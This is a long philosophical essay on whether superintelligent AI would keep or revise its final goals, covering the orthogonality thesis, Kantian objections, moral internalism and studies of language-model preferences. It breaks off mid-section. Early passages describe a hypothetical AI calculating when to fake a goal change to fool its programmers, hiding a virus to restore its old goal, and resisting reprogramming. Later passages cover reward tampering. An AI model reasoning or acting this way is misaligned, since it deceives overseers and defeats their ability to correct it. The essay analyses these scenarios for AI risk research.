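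Their main story is about a paperclip maximizer that has reached human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and the programmers would probably know that. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

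The machine would prefer to fool the programmers into thinking it had changed its goal. Suppose it expects to make 400 million paperclips if it really changes its goal, 1,000 million if it pretends to and isn't caught, and none if it is caught. Pretending is the better choice if its chance of success is above 40%. So this route to a harmless AI depends on how well people can check an AI's goal. Miller and colleagues add that, before changing its goal, the machine might also hide a virus that would later restore the original one, so the changed machine would have to look for such a virus.

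Bargaining gives an agent other reasons to change its final goal. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that finds any share under $80 unbearable will probably get $80, unless it meets another like itself. A paperclip maximizer that expects future enemies might make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the world would contain more paperclips.

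A series of such changes can defeat the original goal. In one example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer ally by each adopting a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its tastes. Suppose fighting would leave 10 billion of each item, while joining would leave 50 billion thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared function, fighting scores 10 and joining scores 25, so they join. The paperclip maximizer has made two changes that it judged to be improvements, and it ends up hating paperclips. To prevent this, it should have paired its first change with a lasting aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original goal.

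The machine doesn't conclude in any of these cases that its old goal was a bad one. The closest case is an agent that wants to maximize the number of souls in heaven and then finds out that there is no heaven. Miller and colleagues accept that the agent might give up the goal as incoherent. But Hume could accept this too, since in his own example his longing for a fruit stops when he learns that it isn't delicious.

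They conclude that an AI's goals will probably depend on its intelligence, because a smarter AI will see more of these opportunities. But they make an exception for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent. Such an AI doesn't need to influence anyone, so the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. The risk argument is mainly about this kind of AI, though it might have had to bargain with people before it became so powerful.

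### Häggström's answers to the four ways

Müller and Cannon give four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. Häggström takes two of them seriously, namely that it might never reflect on the goal, or that it might reflect on the goal without revising it.

He is confident that a superintelligence would think about its instrumental goals, because finding good ones is a hallmark of intelligence. He is unsure how often it would think about its final goal. People sometimes find it useful to look at their lives from a more detached perspective, and they seem to do this more than other animals. By what he calls a wild extrapolation, a superintelligence might do it even more. But he thinks this may depend on how people design the AI.

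He expects that if the AI did think about its final goal, its calculation would almost always lead it to keep the goal, except in special situations like the ultimatum.

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips, see that ecosystems matter more by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it came across a goal that was worthier by that measure.

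Miller and colleagues treat "wireheading" the same way. They say that if a machine tampers with the counter that measures its progress, its goal was always to get a high reading, and people were wrong about what that goal was.

Such answers make it true by definition that a paperclip maximizer never gives up paperclips for something worthier. Two machines could run identical paperclip factories for ten years and then read the same book about ecology, after which one closes its factory and the other doesn't. On Häggström's account, only the second was ever a paperclip maximizer, but nobody could have known this from the factories' output. We can use his account to classify the machines afterwards, but not to determine which kind a very capable machine would be, which is what Lindenfors wanted to know.

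This is the circularity that Häggström admits to, since his answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

### The authority of the present goal

A Kantian can object that the calculation doesn't answer the question. The machine asked whether paperclips were worth making, then used the number of paperclips to decide. In Korsgaard's account, a person who asks whether a desire gives her a reason to act can't answer by noting that acting on the desire would satisfy it. The machine has made the same mistake about its goal.

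A superintelligence should also easily see the mistake in using its goal to decide whether to keep that goal. A staple maximizer that ran this calculation would normally decide in favour of staples, and a machine that wanted to maximize suffering would decide in favour of suffering. If nearly every goal passes a test, passing it is no evidence that a goal is worth pursuing. The Kantian says that once a superintelligence has stepped back from its goal, it can no longer use that goal as the standard. It has to look for reasons that would hold whatever goal it had started with, and Kantians derive morality from those reasons.

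Totschnig (2019) makes a related complaint in *Fully autonomous AI*. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can work towards a fixed goal without human guidance. Kant used the word for the capacity to give oneself the law, which includes choosing one's goal. According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI think no machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense, because changing its final goal would work against that goal. He replies that this view relies on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He thinks an AI that developed a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal. He leaves open whether the law it then gave itself would include respect for human beings.

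Other philosophers doubt that even instrumental reason gives the present goal such authority. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent does nothing instrumentally irrational if it abandons its goal. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints that day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, so when she doesn't paint, she isn't failing to take the means to any of her ends.

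In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and chooses something that will prevent it. That seems right if she cares at that moment about whether the wall will be blue. But a person can hold a goal more weakly, pursuing it while she has it and not minding if she loses it.

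Another commenter puts the difference in symbols. Let $V_t$ be the values an agent has at time *t*, let $s_t$ be the state of the world then, and let $t_0$ be the present. One kind of agent maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$, so it judges the whole future by its present values and will protect them. A second kind maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$, so it judges each moment by the values it will have at that moment. The commenter points out that this agent would want to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve, such as owning one paperclip. Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping its goal would not make an AI a bad instrumental reasoner. They don't predict that AIs will switch goals in this way.

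If they are right, goal-content integrity depends on the kind of values an agent has as well as on how well it reasons. That qualifies Bostrom's thesis, which is meant to cover agents very unlike us. It is less reassuring about the machines people will build, because the same commenter expects those to be the self-protecting kind, given that humans are roughly like that, current AIs seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that are different.

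The Kantian seems right that the calculation gives the machine no ground for thinking that paperclips are worth making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a similar case, in which a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and he knows that pressing a certain button would do it. If he intends to press it, his intentions fit together. On theories that base reasons on value, he presumably ought not to intend any such thing, but that doesn't make him less dangerous. Häggström's machine could likewise agree that the staple maximizer reasons just as well as it does and keep making paperclips, because the lack of a justification doesn't reduce the number of paperclips. The Kantian still has to show that a capable machine would regard the lack of a justification as a problem.

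### A goal of doing whatever is worth doing

Some machines would regard it as a problem if their final goal turned out not to be worth pursuing. A designer can set a final goal by describing what the machine should bring about, for example as many paperclips as possible. Or she can tell the machine to pursue whatever is worth pursuing, and perhaps add that this is probably paperclips.

Suppose each machine has to decide whether to clear a forest for a new factory. On a scale from 0 to 10, clearing it scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for ecosystems, while leaving it scores 2 for paperclips and 10 for ecosystems. Both machines think there is a probability *q* that paperclips are what is worth pursuing, and otherwise it is ecosystems. The first machine ignores *q* when it acts. The second weights the scores by it, so clearing the forest is worth $10q$, and leaving it is worth:

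$$2q + 10(1-q) = 10 - 8q$$

Both machines begin with *q* at 90%. Then they read a very good argument for preserving ecosystems, and both lower *q* to 20%.

| | Clear the forest | Leave the forest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described goal, before and after | 10 | 2 | Clear |
| "Whatever is worth pursuing", *q* = 90% | 9 | 2.8 | Clear |
| "Whatever is worth pursuing", *q* = 20% | 2 | 8.4 | Leave |

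Both machines have read the same argument and drawn the same conclusion, but only the second changes its plans, as it would whenever *q* fell below about 56%. The second is the machine Lindenfors had in mind, and Häggström can truthfully say that it has kept its final goal throughout. To protect that goal, it would even resist a programmer who tried to make it want paperclips no matter what.

A Kantian will say that every agent that really reflects is of the second kind, because asking whether an end is worth having shows that the agent cares about the answer. This is plausible about people. A person who became convinced that her life's work was worthless and felt no inclination to change anything would seem ill or insincere. But the first machine also estimates *q*, perhaps to predict which arguments will persuade environmentalists. If that doesn't count as Kantian reflection, then such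 reflection takes more than the ability to reason well about what is worth pursuing, and the risk argument requires only a machine that has this ability and lacks the rest of what Kantian reflection involves.

The second machine isn't necessarily safe. If its standard for what is worth pursuing is bad, reflection could lead it to replace a harmless goal with a terrible one.

### Why people revise their ends

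Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to be different needs to explain why.

Dung first suggests that we might take people's final goals to be basic biological drives. People don't revise their goals of eating and breathing, so on this view they are no more flexible than the paperclip maximizer. The comparison isn't very convincing. A hunger striker still wants food, but she no longer acts on that want. The paperclip maximizer is frightening because it has no other goal, but a machine that wanted paperclips only in the way that people want food might sometimes refuse them for the sake of something else.

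Dung's other explanation is that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. He has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can and its designers decide what earns reward. Such systems often become very good at exploiting a badly chosen reward. In a video game, for example, one may circle forever because that collects points. Its skill has made it better at getting points without changing what it pursues.

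This explanation is better, though it covers only where a goal comes from. People didn't choose the first goals that evolution and upbringing gave them, but they later learned to question those goals. The system going round in circles may never have had a thought about its reward that it could question. Dung says it is an open question whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward, and he isn't sure his reasoning extends to systems trained in other ways.

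Häggström attributes human flexibility to people's confusion about what they ultimately want, and he thinks this confusion also makes them easy to sway. Bostrom says something similar about people whose values drift, but he thinks people sometimes knowingly change the values themselves. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child because she expects to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. Bostrom suggests this may serve a value she already has, such as wanting to become a person who cares about someone in that way.

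A man who has spent twenty years on a family feud and knows exactly whom he wants to kill might stop because he realizes that his enemy's sons have done nothing to deserve it. Confusion about goals doesn't explain his change of mind, though it is a good explanation of why someone drifts from law to pottery. Häggström could answer that the man must also have cared about fairness, and that this overruled his wish for revenge. A Kantian would say that he needn't have wanted to be fair beforehand, as long as he could see that the sons' innocence was a reason to stop.

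Nobody can settle that by looking at the man. But if Häggström's answer is right, people revise their final goals because they have several and can judge one by another. A machine could then do the same if it had several final goals, but not if it had only one, and the risk argument doesn't guarantee that a powerful AI would have just one.

### If no goal is better than another

Müller and Cannon also considered whether relativism could save the risk argument. If no final goal were better than any other, a superintelligence would have no standard by which to judge its goals, and the orthogonality thesis would hold for general as well as instrumental intelligence. They objected that nobody had defended this assumption and that it would rule out any discussion of whether extinction was bad.

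In reply, Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Blackburn thinks that putting "it is true that" before a moral claim adds nothing to it, and he is as certain as any believer in objective morality that stomping on babies is wrong.

This answers the complaint about discussion but not the demand for an argument, since people could debate ethics with great conviction whether or not there were objective moral truths. A better answer is that the risk argument doesn't depend on relativism. The machine with the described goal clears the forest even when it is 80% sure that there is something better to do, and it would do the same if it were certain. Bostrom explicitly allows that there may be objective moral facts.

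Relativism would also be an odd reason for keeping a goal. If no goal is better than another, then preserving ecosystems is no worse than making paperclips, and only the machine's existing preference keeps it making paperclips. A machine that was instead looking for whatever is worth pursuing might conclude that nothing is, and it is hard to guess what it would do next.

### Where goals might come to rest

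Häggström ends with a more general picture, which he credits to Armstrong. Each possible final goal is a point in a space. As an AI reflects and revises its goal, it moves from point to point, and it may eventually reach a goal it no longer revises. The question is how many such goals there are.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI would keep most final goals after reflecting on them, so it will generally stay close to the goal its designers gave it. If there is one true morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would find and follow, such agents will all end up with the same goal, whatever their designers chose. The AI might also keep changing its goal and never settle on one.

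Häggström is interested in the cases in between. Suppose that reflection would lead a superintelligence from any starting goal to one of five final goals, and that two of these would be acceptable to people. Designers would have less freedom than Bostrom's thesis implies, but their choice of starting goal would still matter a great deal. They would have to work out which starting goals lead to the two acceptable ones. The orthogonality thesis would not correctly describe the goals superintelligences end up with, but the machine could still be a danger to everyone.

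A single resting point needn't be moral either. Miller and colleagues imagine a universe in which many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and any that falls slightly behind is destroyed. Each could gain a small advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about being a good ally or a frightening enemy. Unless they agreed to stop changing their goals, the survivors might all end up with almost the same utility function. There might also be several resting points. If aggressive AIs do best against passive ones but ruin each other when they meet, the population could settle into a mixture of the two. A paperclip maximizer that survived would probably still care slightly about paperclips, because it would have protected that part of its goal each time it changed the rest. It would care about people only as far as that helped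 it survive.

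## Judging what is right without being moved by it

Suppose a paperclip maximizer correctly concludes that it would be wrong to demolish a hospital for the steel. It might explain why to others and demolish the hospital anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, because they disagree about how judging that something is wrong relates to wanting not to do it.

### Internalism and externalism

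Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists deny this. *Kant's Analysis of Obligation* (Korsgaard, 1989) describes the kind of case they have in mind, in which someone understands that an action is right, and why, but has no motive to do it.

Simple internalism is the view that anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. This fits how people treat each other's moral claims. If a colleague tells you that eating meat is wrong and then cheerfully orders a steak every day, you will probably doubt that she meant it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) uses a similar example to introduce the view.

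That motivation may be very weak. The colleague could satisfy simple internalism by feeling a twinge of reluctance before each steak.

Many philosophers think even simple internalism is too strong. A severely depressed man may judge that he ought to visit his sick mother, yet have no motivation to go. Internalists have therefore often claimed only that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it if she meets a further condition. Björklund and colleagues describe three popular versions of this condition: she must be psychologically normal, practically rational, or perceptive enough about morality to really grasp what is right.

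### Why a mere optimizer is not a counterexample to Korsgaard

Korsgaard thinks morality must both bind people and be able to move them, and she describes how eighteenth-century philosophers struggled to explain both. Francis Hutcheson thought God had given people a moral sense that approves of benevolence, and admitted that God could have given them one that approved of malice. Richard Price objected that if this were true, nothing would really be obligatory. Hume thought reason alone moves nobody, which left philosophers who based morality on reason to explain how morality could move people.

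Both problems apply to machines. Designers might build a machine that enjoys malice as easily as one that enjoys kindness. They might also build one that recognizes what is right but isn't motivated to do it.

Korsgaard's solution is to connect reasons to motivation only in rational people. Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, quotes her requirement that claims about practical reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons". A good reason may therefore fail to move someone who is enraged, grieving or ill. This is strictly a requirement on reasons rather than on moral judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* classifies it that way. But Björklund and colleagues also list Korsgaard among those who think moral judgement motivates practically rational people.

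A mere optimizer that accepts a proof that killing is wrong, and kills anyway, doesn't refute Korsgaard's view. She can say that the machine isn't practically rational in her sense, just as she can say it of someone too angry to listen to reason. But because her view depends on this condition, it gives no assurance about a machine that isn't practically rational in this sense, and skill at planning doesn't establish that a machine is.

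In a passage Russell quotes, Korsgaard allows that we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends but isn't motivated by that reasoning. Such a being would be harmless, because it would never carry out its plans. A mere optimizer is more worrying, because it is motivated by its conclusions about means but not by its conclusions about right and wrong.

Russell objects that Korsgaard explains only why reasons sometimes fail to move people. She thinks no special mechanism is needed when they succeed, just as a rational person needs none to believe the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that believing involves no movement, whereas a practical reason has to set a body in motion, and we can ask how. He compares this to fire, where it is reasonable to ask why dry logs catch as well as why a damp one didn't.

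Korsgaard can answer that every rational being has the capacity to be moved by pure practical reason. Russell thinks this describes what a rational agent must be like without explaining how the capacity works. His objection doesn't show that people lack the capacity, but if nobody can explain how a judgement leads to action, an engineer can't assume that a machine she has built to reason well will have that capacity.

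### The Moral Realism Tall Order

A stronger view would give people more protection. In Häggström (2018), *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is one of four possible challenges to the theory behind the risk argument. Realism alone isn't enough, because a machine might never discover the truths or might not care about them. Häggström later gave the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the combination of claims that would be enough:

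1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He calls the third claim moral internalism, but it is much stronger than the views that most internalists defend.

| View | What it implies about an agent that sincerely judges killing to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Externalism | It may have no motivation to refrain |
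| Conditional internalism of Korsgaard's kind | It has some motivation to refrain if it is practically rational |
| Simple internalism | It has at least some motivation to refrain |
| Third claim of the Tall Order | It refrains if it is sufficiently intelligent |

An intelligent agent that felt a faint reluctance to kill, and killed anyway, would be compatible with simple internalism but not with the Tall Order.

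Häggström concedes that this combination would defeat most of his defence of the risk argument. It would still leave open what morality requires a superintelligence to do about human survival. He remarks that the universe would be very benign if the Tall Order were true, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tried to make things better. This shows how strong a claim the Tall Order is, though it isn't an argument against it.

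Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it a probability between zero and one. Suppose someone thinks it has a 20% chance of being true, that people would be safe if it were, and that there would be a 10% chance of catastrophe if it weren't. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order reduces the risk without eliminating it.

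### Why the survey figures don't multiply

Dung notes that realism and internalism are both reasonably popular among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. He gives these figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
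| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If the same people answered both questions, anywhere from about 7% to 41% of metaethicists could accept both realism and internalism. Multiplying 65.35% by 41.18% gives about 27%, but that figure is correct only if realists are exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, in which case the true figure is lower than 27%.

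The overlap still wouldn't measure support for the Tall Order. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, although Dung says few philosophers now defend it. Some of the internalists may also accept only a conditional form of internalism. Even an exact count of the philosophers who believe something wouldn't show how likely it is to be true.

### Dung on what internalism implies

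Dung assumes for the sake of argument that a strong, unconditional version of internalism is true, and argues that it still wouldn't guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral.

Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what making one will cause. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this and implies only that the machine wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

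Björklund and colleagues borrow an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but that is because we don't call an object a planet unless it does, not because something in its makeup forces it into orbit. An astronomer who finds a large rock drifting between the stars can infer that it isn't a planet, but not that it will soon go into orbit. Similarly, if nothing counts as a moral judgement without motivation, we can't infer that an AI with excellent views about ethics will become motivated.

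Dung's reply means that one step in the argument from the Tall Order fails. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, then uses internalism to infer that it would be motivated by them. But if knowing a moral truth requires sincerely judging it to be true, and sincerity requires motivation, then the machine's intelligence isn't enough to establish that it has this knowledge. It may know everything about ethics that an agent can know without being motivated, and still not know the moral truths in this sense.

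A Kantian could object that sincere moral judgement is a cognitive achievement, so a machine without it would fall short of superintelligence. Dung answers that when internalists deny that an unmoved agent makes sincere moral judgements, their reason is that its judgements lack the right motivational role, which has nothing to do with its intelligence. This reply is convincing for views like Tresan's, but less so for philosophers who think a perceptive person sees what is right and is moved by seeing it, because they can say that the unmoved machine has failed to see something. Even then, we would need to know whether that failure would make the machine any worse at getting steel.

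Some internalists treat their view as an empirical claim rather than a claim about concepts. Björklund and colleagues report that Jesse Prinz bases his on evidence about child development, emotion and psychopathy. He argues that moral judgements are dispositions to have emotional reactions, and that these reactions motivate people. If he is right, a person who makes a moral judgement will normally feel some pull to act on it. But his evidence comes from humans, and a machine might reach the same verdicts about right and wrong without any emotional reactions.

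### Amoralists and psychopaths

The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality well but is unmoved by it. Dung's example could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice on keeping promises but feels no motivation to keep her own. Externalists take her to be making ordinary moral judgements. Internalists have to deny this. Some say she uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong, and others say she hasn't mastered the concept.

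The professor may break her promises whichever description is correct, so the dispute helps little with the risk argument. An externalist would say that an AI like her knew it was doing wrong, and an internalist would deny that it really thought so, but they could agree about everything it was going to do.

Some internalists think amoralists are conceivable only against a background of people who do care about morality. Björklund and colleagues describe a woman who used to live a life of service and still says such a life is good, but now cares only about herself. It seems natural to say that she has lost her motivation without changing her mind. We may be less willing to accept that someone who never cared about anyone really thinks such a life is good. The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks an unmoved person can still make moral judgements, as long as they are connected to a practice in which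 such judgements often motivate people.

Even if Dreier's version of internalism is true, an AI that learned the word "wrong" from human writing might sincerely judge that killing is wrong and yet have no motivation to refrain. It would have learned to make moral judgements from people, who are often moved by theirs.

Psychopaths may be real amoralists, people who judge what is right without being moved by it, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, and most said a psychopath can understand moral requirements without being motivated to follow them. This is evidence about how people use the concept of moral judgement, not about psychopaths. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued from studies of psychopaths that psychopaths' apparent moral judgements are too inconsistent to involve a real grasp of moral concepts.

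Adina Roskies pointed to a different group, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients passed tests of moral thinking but seemed unmoved by moral considerations. Critics questioned whether they really had moral beliefs and whether they lacked moral motivation. Björklund and colleagues also report a worry that internalists and externalists will each interpret such cases to fit their existing concept of moral judgement.

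Dung's conclusion doesn't depend on who is right about psychopaths. If psychopaths make sincere moral judgements without being motivated by them, simple internalism is false. If they don't, they are not a counterexample to it, but a person can still plan a fraud without making any sincere moral judgements.

Kennett and Fine's interpretation does raise a difficulty for Dung, however. If people who lack moral motivation also reason badly about morality, then psychopaths aren't examples of excellent moral reasoning without motivation. Dung's professor is such an example, but she is imaginary. So we can't infer from psychopaths that a machine with a superb understanding of ethics would probably lack moral motivation. Psychopaths are better evidence that an agent can be dangerous without such an understanding.

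### Müller and Cannon's three questions

Müller and Cannon consider whether a defender could repair the risk argument by adding the premise that a superintelligent AI may have moral insight without moral motivation. They call this a possibility but think it raises three questions:

- Is moral insight without moral motivation possible?
- Is superintelligent AI without motivation possible?
- Would superintelligent AI without motivation be an existential risk?

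Externalists hold that a machine could have moral insight without being moved by it. Strong internalists deny this if "insight" includes sincere moral judgement, but they can accept that an unmoved machine might predict moral judgements and write excellent books about ethics, which is all the risk argument requires.

The other two questions omit the word "moral", but an AI can lack moral motivation and still have other motivations. The paperclip maximizer is highly motivated and lacks only the motivation to do what is right, much as a man with no interest in music may be very interested in money. Müller and Cannon suggest that an AI without moral motivation might have no motivation at all. An AI with no motivation would presumably be dangerous mainly if people used its answers to do harm.

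Müller and Cannon also say that this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, because once we assume that the AI has no moral motivation, we no longer need the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But if Dung reads the thesis correctly, this assumption adds nothing to it, because the thesis already allows for a machine that understands ethics and doesn't care. Müller and Cannon are still right to ask for an argument, because the risk argument requires such a machine to be a realistic prospect, not just a possibility.

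### Seeing that something is worth pursuing

A moral realist may think this discussion underestimates what a superintelligence would learn. Besides learning what people call wrong, it would see that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter, much as it would see that a proof is valid. A machine capable of taking over the world would certainly know a great deal of mathematics, and nobody discovers mathematical truths by observation. If the machine could discover those truths by thinking, perhaps it could discover moral truths in the same way.

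Dung reports an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that seems to support this. Very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception), while large parts of the German population did. The scientists' intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But they were also human beings raised to care about other people, and the regime threatened many of them personally. The example suggests that intelligence can help people who already care about right and wrong apply that concern, but it doesn't show that intelligence would make a machine care if it didn't already.

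The comparison with mathematics also has limits. The machine would make fewer paperclips if it got arithmetic wrong, but Bostrom suggested that moral mistakes might not reduce its output. A good general reasoner might still find the moral truth, since it would presumably learn many truths it had no use for. But it could know that a theorem was true without being moved to act, and the realist needs knowledge of moral truths to motivate it.

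Realists can reply that they are different, because seeing that something is worth pursuing means seeing a reason to pursue it. A woman who burns her hand pulls it away without first observing that pain is bad and then looking for a motive to act. If all knowledge of value were like that, a superintelligence that had it would certainly be moved. But the woman's own pain moves her because she feels it, and she may know just as surely that a stranger is in pain and do nothing. To reach the Tall Order, the realist would have to show that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have the same motivating knowledge of other people's pain that the woman has of her own.

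### What an unmoved machine couldn't do

If the realist can't show this, an AI without sincere moral judgement might be less dangerous because it lacked some useful ability. But it could presumably still know what people think is wrong, as an atheist can know a religion's dietary rules. It could also write a moving speech about its respect for the sick without meaning any of it.

A machine that isn't moved by its moral judgments might predict some people's reactions badly. If Kennett and Fine are right about psychopaths, people who lack moral motivation tend to have a poor grasp of moral concepts, and the machine might have a similar weakness. It could know that people object to demolishing hospitals and still fail to foresee their outrage at something new, which would give people a better chance of stopping it. But it could reduce the weakness by learning from its mistakes or by testing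 its plans on people first, and it could do either without starting to care about the patients.

A lack of trust might be a more serious limitation. The paperclip maximizer that Miller and colleagues describe changed its goal because its programmers wouldn't have believed its promises, and a machine without sincere moral judgement might have the same trouble getting control of a steelworks. Whether it did would again depend on how well people could check its motives.

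## Whether moral competence and general intelligence are learned together

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true and a highly intelligent machine can lack moral motivation, training might hardly ever produce such a dangerous machine. Developers make an AI capable by training it, not by picking one at random from all possible AIs, and it might learn some moral competence in the process.

### Railton's hypothesis

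The philosopher Peter Railton defends an idea like this in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). According to Dung, Railton hypothesizes that learning moral values and learning to respond well to other features of one's surroundings depend on each other. If the two abilities have a common basis, Railton writes, then a sensitivity to moral considerations "could be a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence", one that nobody could easily remove without seriously damaging the system's other abilities.

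A child might learn moral competence and general intelligence together. Suppose she grabs a toy and her friend cries. To learn from this, she has to notice the crying, work out what caused it, and remember it the next time she wants a toy. A child who ignored other people's distress would miss a lot of evidence about what they want and what they will do next. She would probably also have fewer friends and get less help, which matters because people learn much of what they know from each other.

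Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If people who lack moral sensitivity also learn badly about things unrelated to morality, the two kinds of learning may well be connected. Kennett and Fine's view that psychopaths have no real grasp of moral concepts fits this hypothesis, but it concerns only their moral understanding. Railton also needs evidence that psychopaths have deficits outside morality and that the moral deficit causes them. Both could instead have a common cause, as when a stroke damages a person's speech and the use of her right hand.

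Dung, by contrast, mentions psychopaths as possible amoralists. If he is right about some of them, their moral understanding developed without moral motivation. The research on psychopathy that philosophers cite in this debate therefore supports only the fairly modest conclusion that moral and other learning may be connected in humans. It is weak evidence about machines, because a child learns about distress from a few people whose goodwill she needs, while a machine can read millions of descriptions of distress without needing anyone's goodwill.

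"Responsive" is also ambiguous. A system can respond to a moral consideration by detecting it, or by giving it weight when deciding what to do. A fraudster who targets lonely widows is very good at detecting loneliness. A capable machine would probably learn this skill, but people would be safe only if it also gave their interests some weight.

### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

Railton's conclusion implies that a superintelligence would very probably have decent goals, though he doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral. Dung accepts that this conclusion is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis. Dung thinks that someone who wants to undermine the thesis has to show that an AI needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

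His evidence that it doesn't need them comes from reinforcement learning. He argues that designers can train a system to excel at getting almost any reward. They could reward one copy of a program for finishing a car race quickly and another for ramming the other cars, and both might learn to drive very well. Even large models capable of sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something as simple as a video game score.

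Dung notes that, in practice, the reward must not be too rare. A chess beginner who was told only when they won, and who never won, would have nothing to learn from. This limits how designers deliver the reward, but they can still reward almost anything.

The argument also relies on an undemanding idea of a goal. Dung treats a system's goals as descriptions of patterns in its behaviour, so the game-playing program that circles forever has the goal of collecting points. This seems good enough for discussing danger, which depends on what a machine does.

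Dung isn't sure, however, that the argument extends to broad real-world ability or to other kinds of training. If only some rewards could teach broad ability, developers who wanted a broadly able system would have to choose among those rewards, which would indirectly limit the system's goals. This is the most promising line of argument for Railton, but the limit might have nothing to do with morality. A system might learn a very wide range of skills from rewards for passing software tests, proving theorems and making accurate forecasts, without being rewarded for kindness.

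A system that has only learned to imitate examples may have no clear final goal, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that such systems can't have goals at all. Language models start this way, by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning afterwards, using people's ratings of the answers. So unlike the system in the video game case, a language model has already read a great deal about right and wrong before anyone rewards it for anything.

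### Preferences that become more consistent

Experiments on language models can test parts of this dispute, but they measure three different things: moral knowledge, such as whether a model can recognize that an act is wrong; what a model says about its own goals and values when asked; and conduct. A bank clerk could pass an ethics exam, tell her manager that she would never steal, and then steal from the till. Railton's hypothesis is reassuring only if good conduct comes with general intelligence.

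*Utility Engineering* (2025) compares the preferences of language models of different sizes. The larger models are more decisive, and they answer more consistently when the same comparison comes in a different form. They also have fewer circular preferences, such as preferring outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no utility function can represent. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models the rate is below 1%. A utility function also predicts the choices of larger models more accurately.

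The study measured stated preferences, so it doesn't show that a model would act on them. But it does suggest that some features of a value system develop as models grow, which is the kind of pattern Railton would expect. Consistency wouldn't make a model safe, though. A model that always ranked its developer's profits above human lives would have consistent preferences, as would Gibbard's coherent Caligula.

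### How far narrow training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on bad behaviour in one narrow kind of task can make it behave badly in general. One explanation, the "persona selection model", is that a language model learns to imitate many characters as it learns to predict text, and later training mostly brings out one of them. A few examples of bad behaviour may then bring out a generally bad character.

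Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to follow instructions but gave it no safety training. They then wrote four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles. One is Kantian and forbids treating people merely as means. The others describe a consequentialist agent that judges acts by their results, a virtuous agent modelled on Aristotle's ethics, and a subordinate agent that leaves its ultimate ends to human beings.

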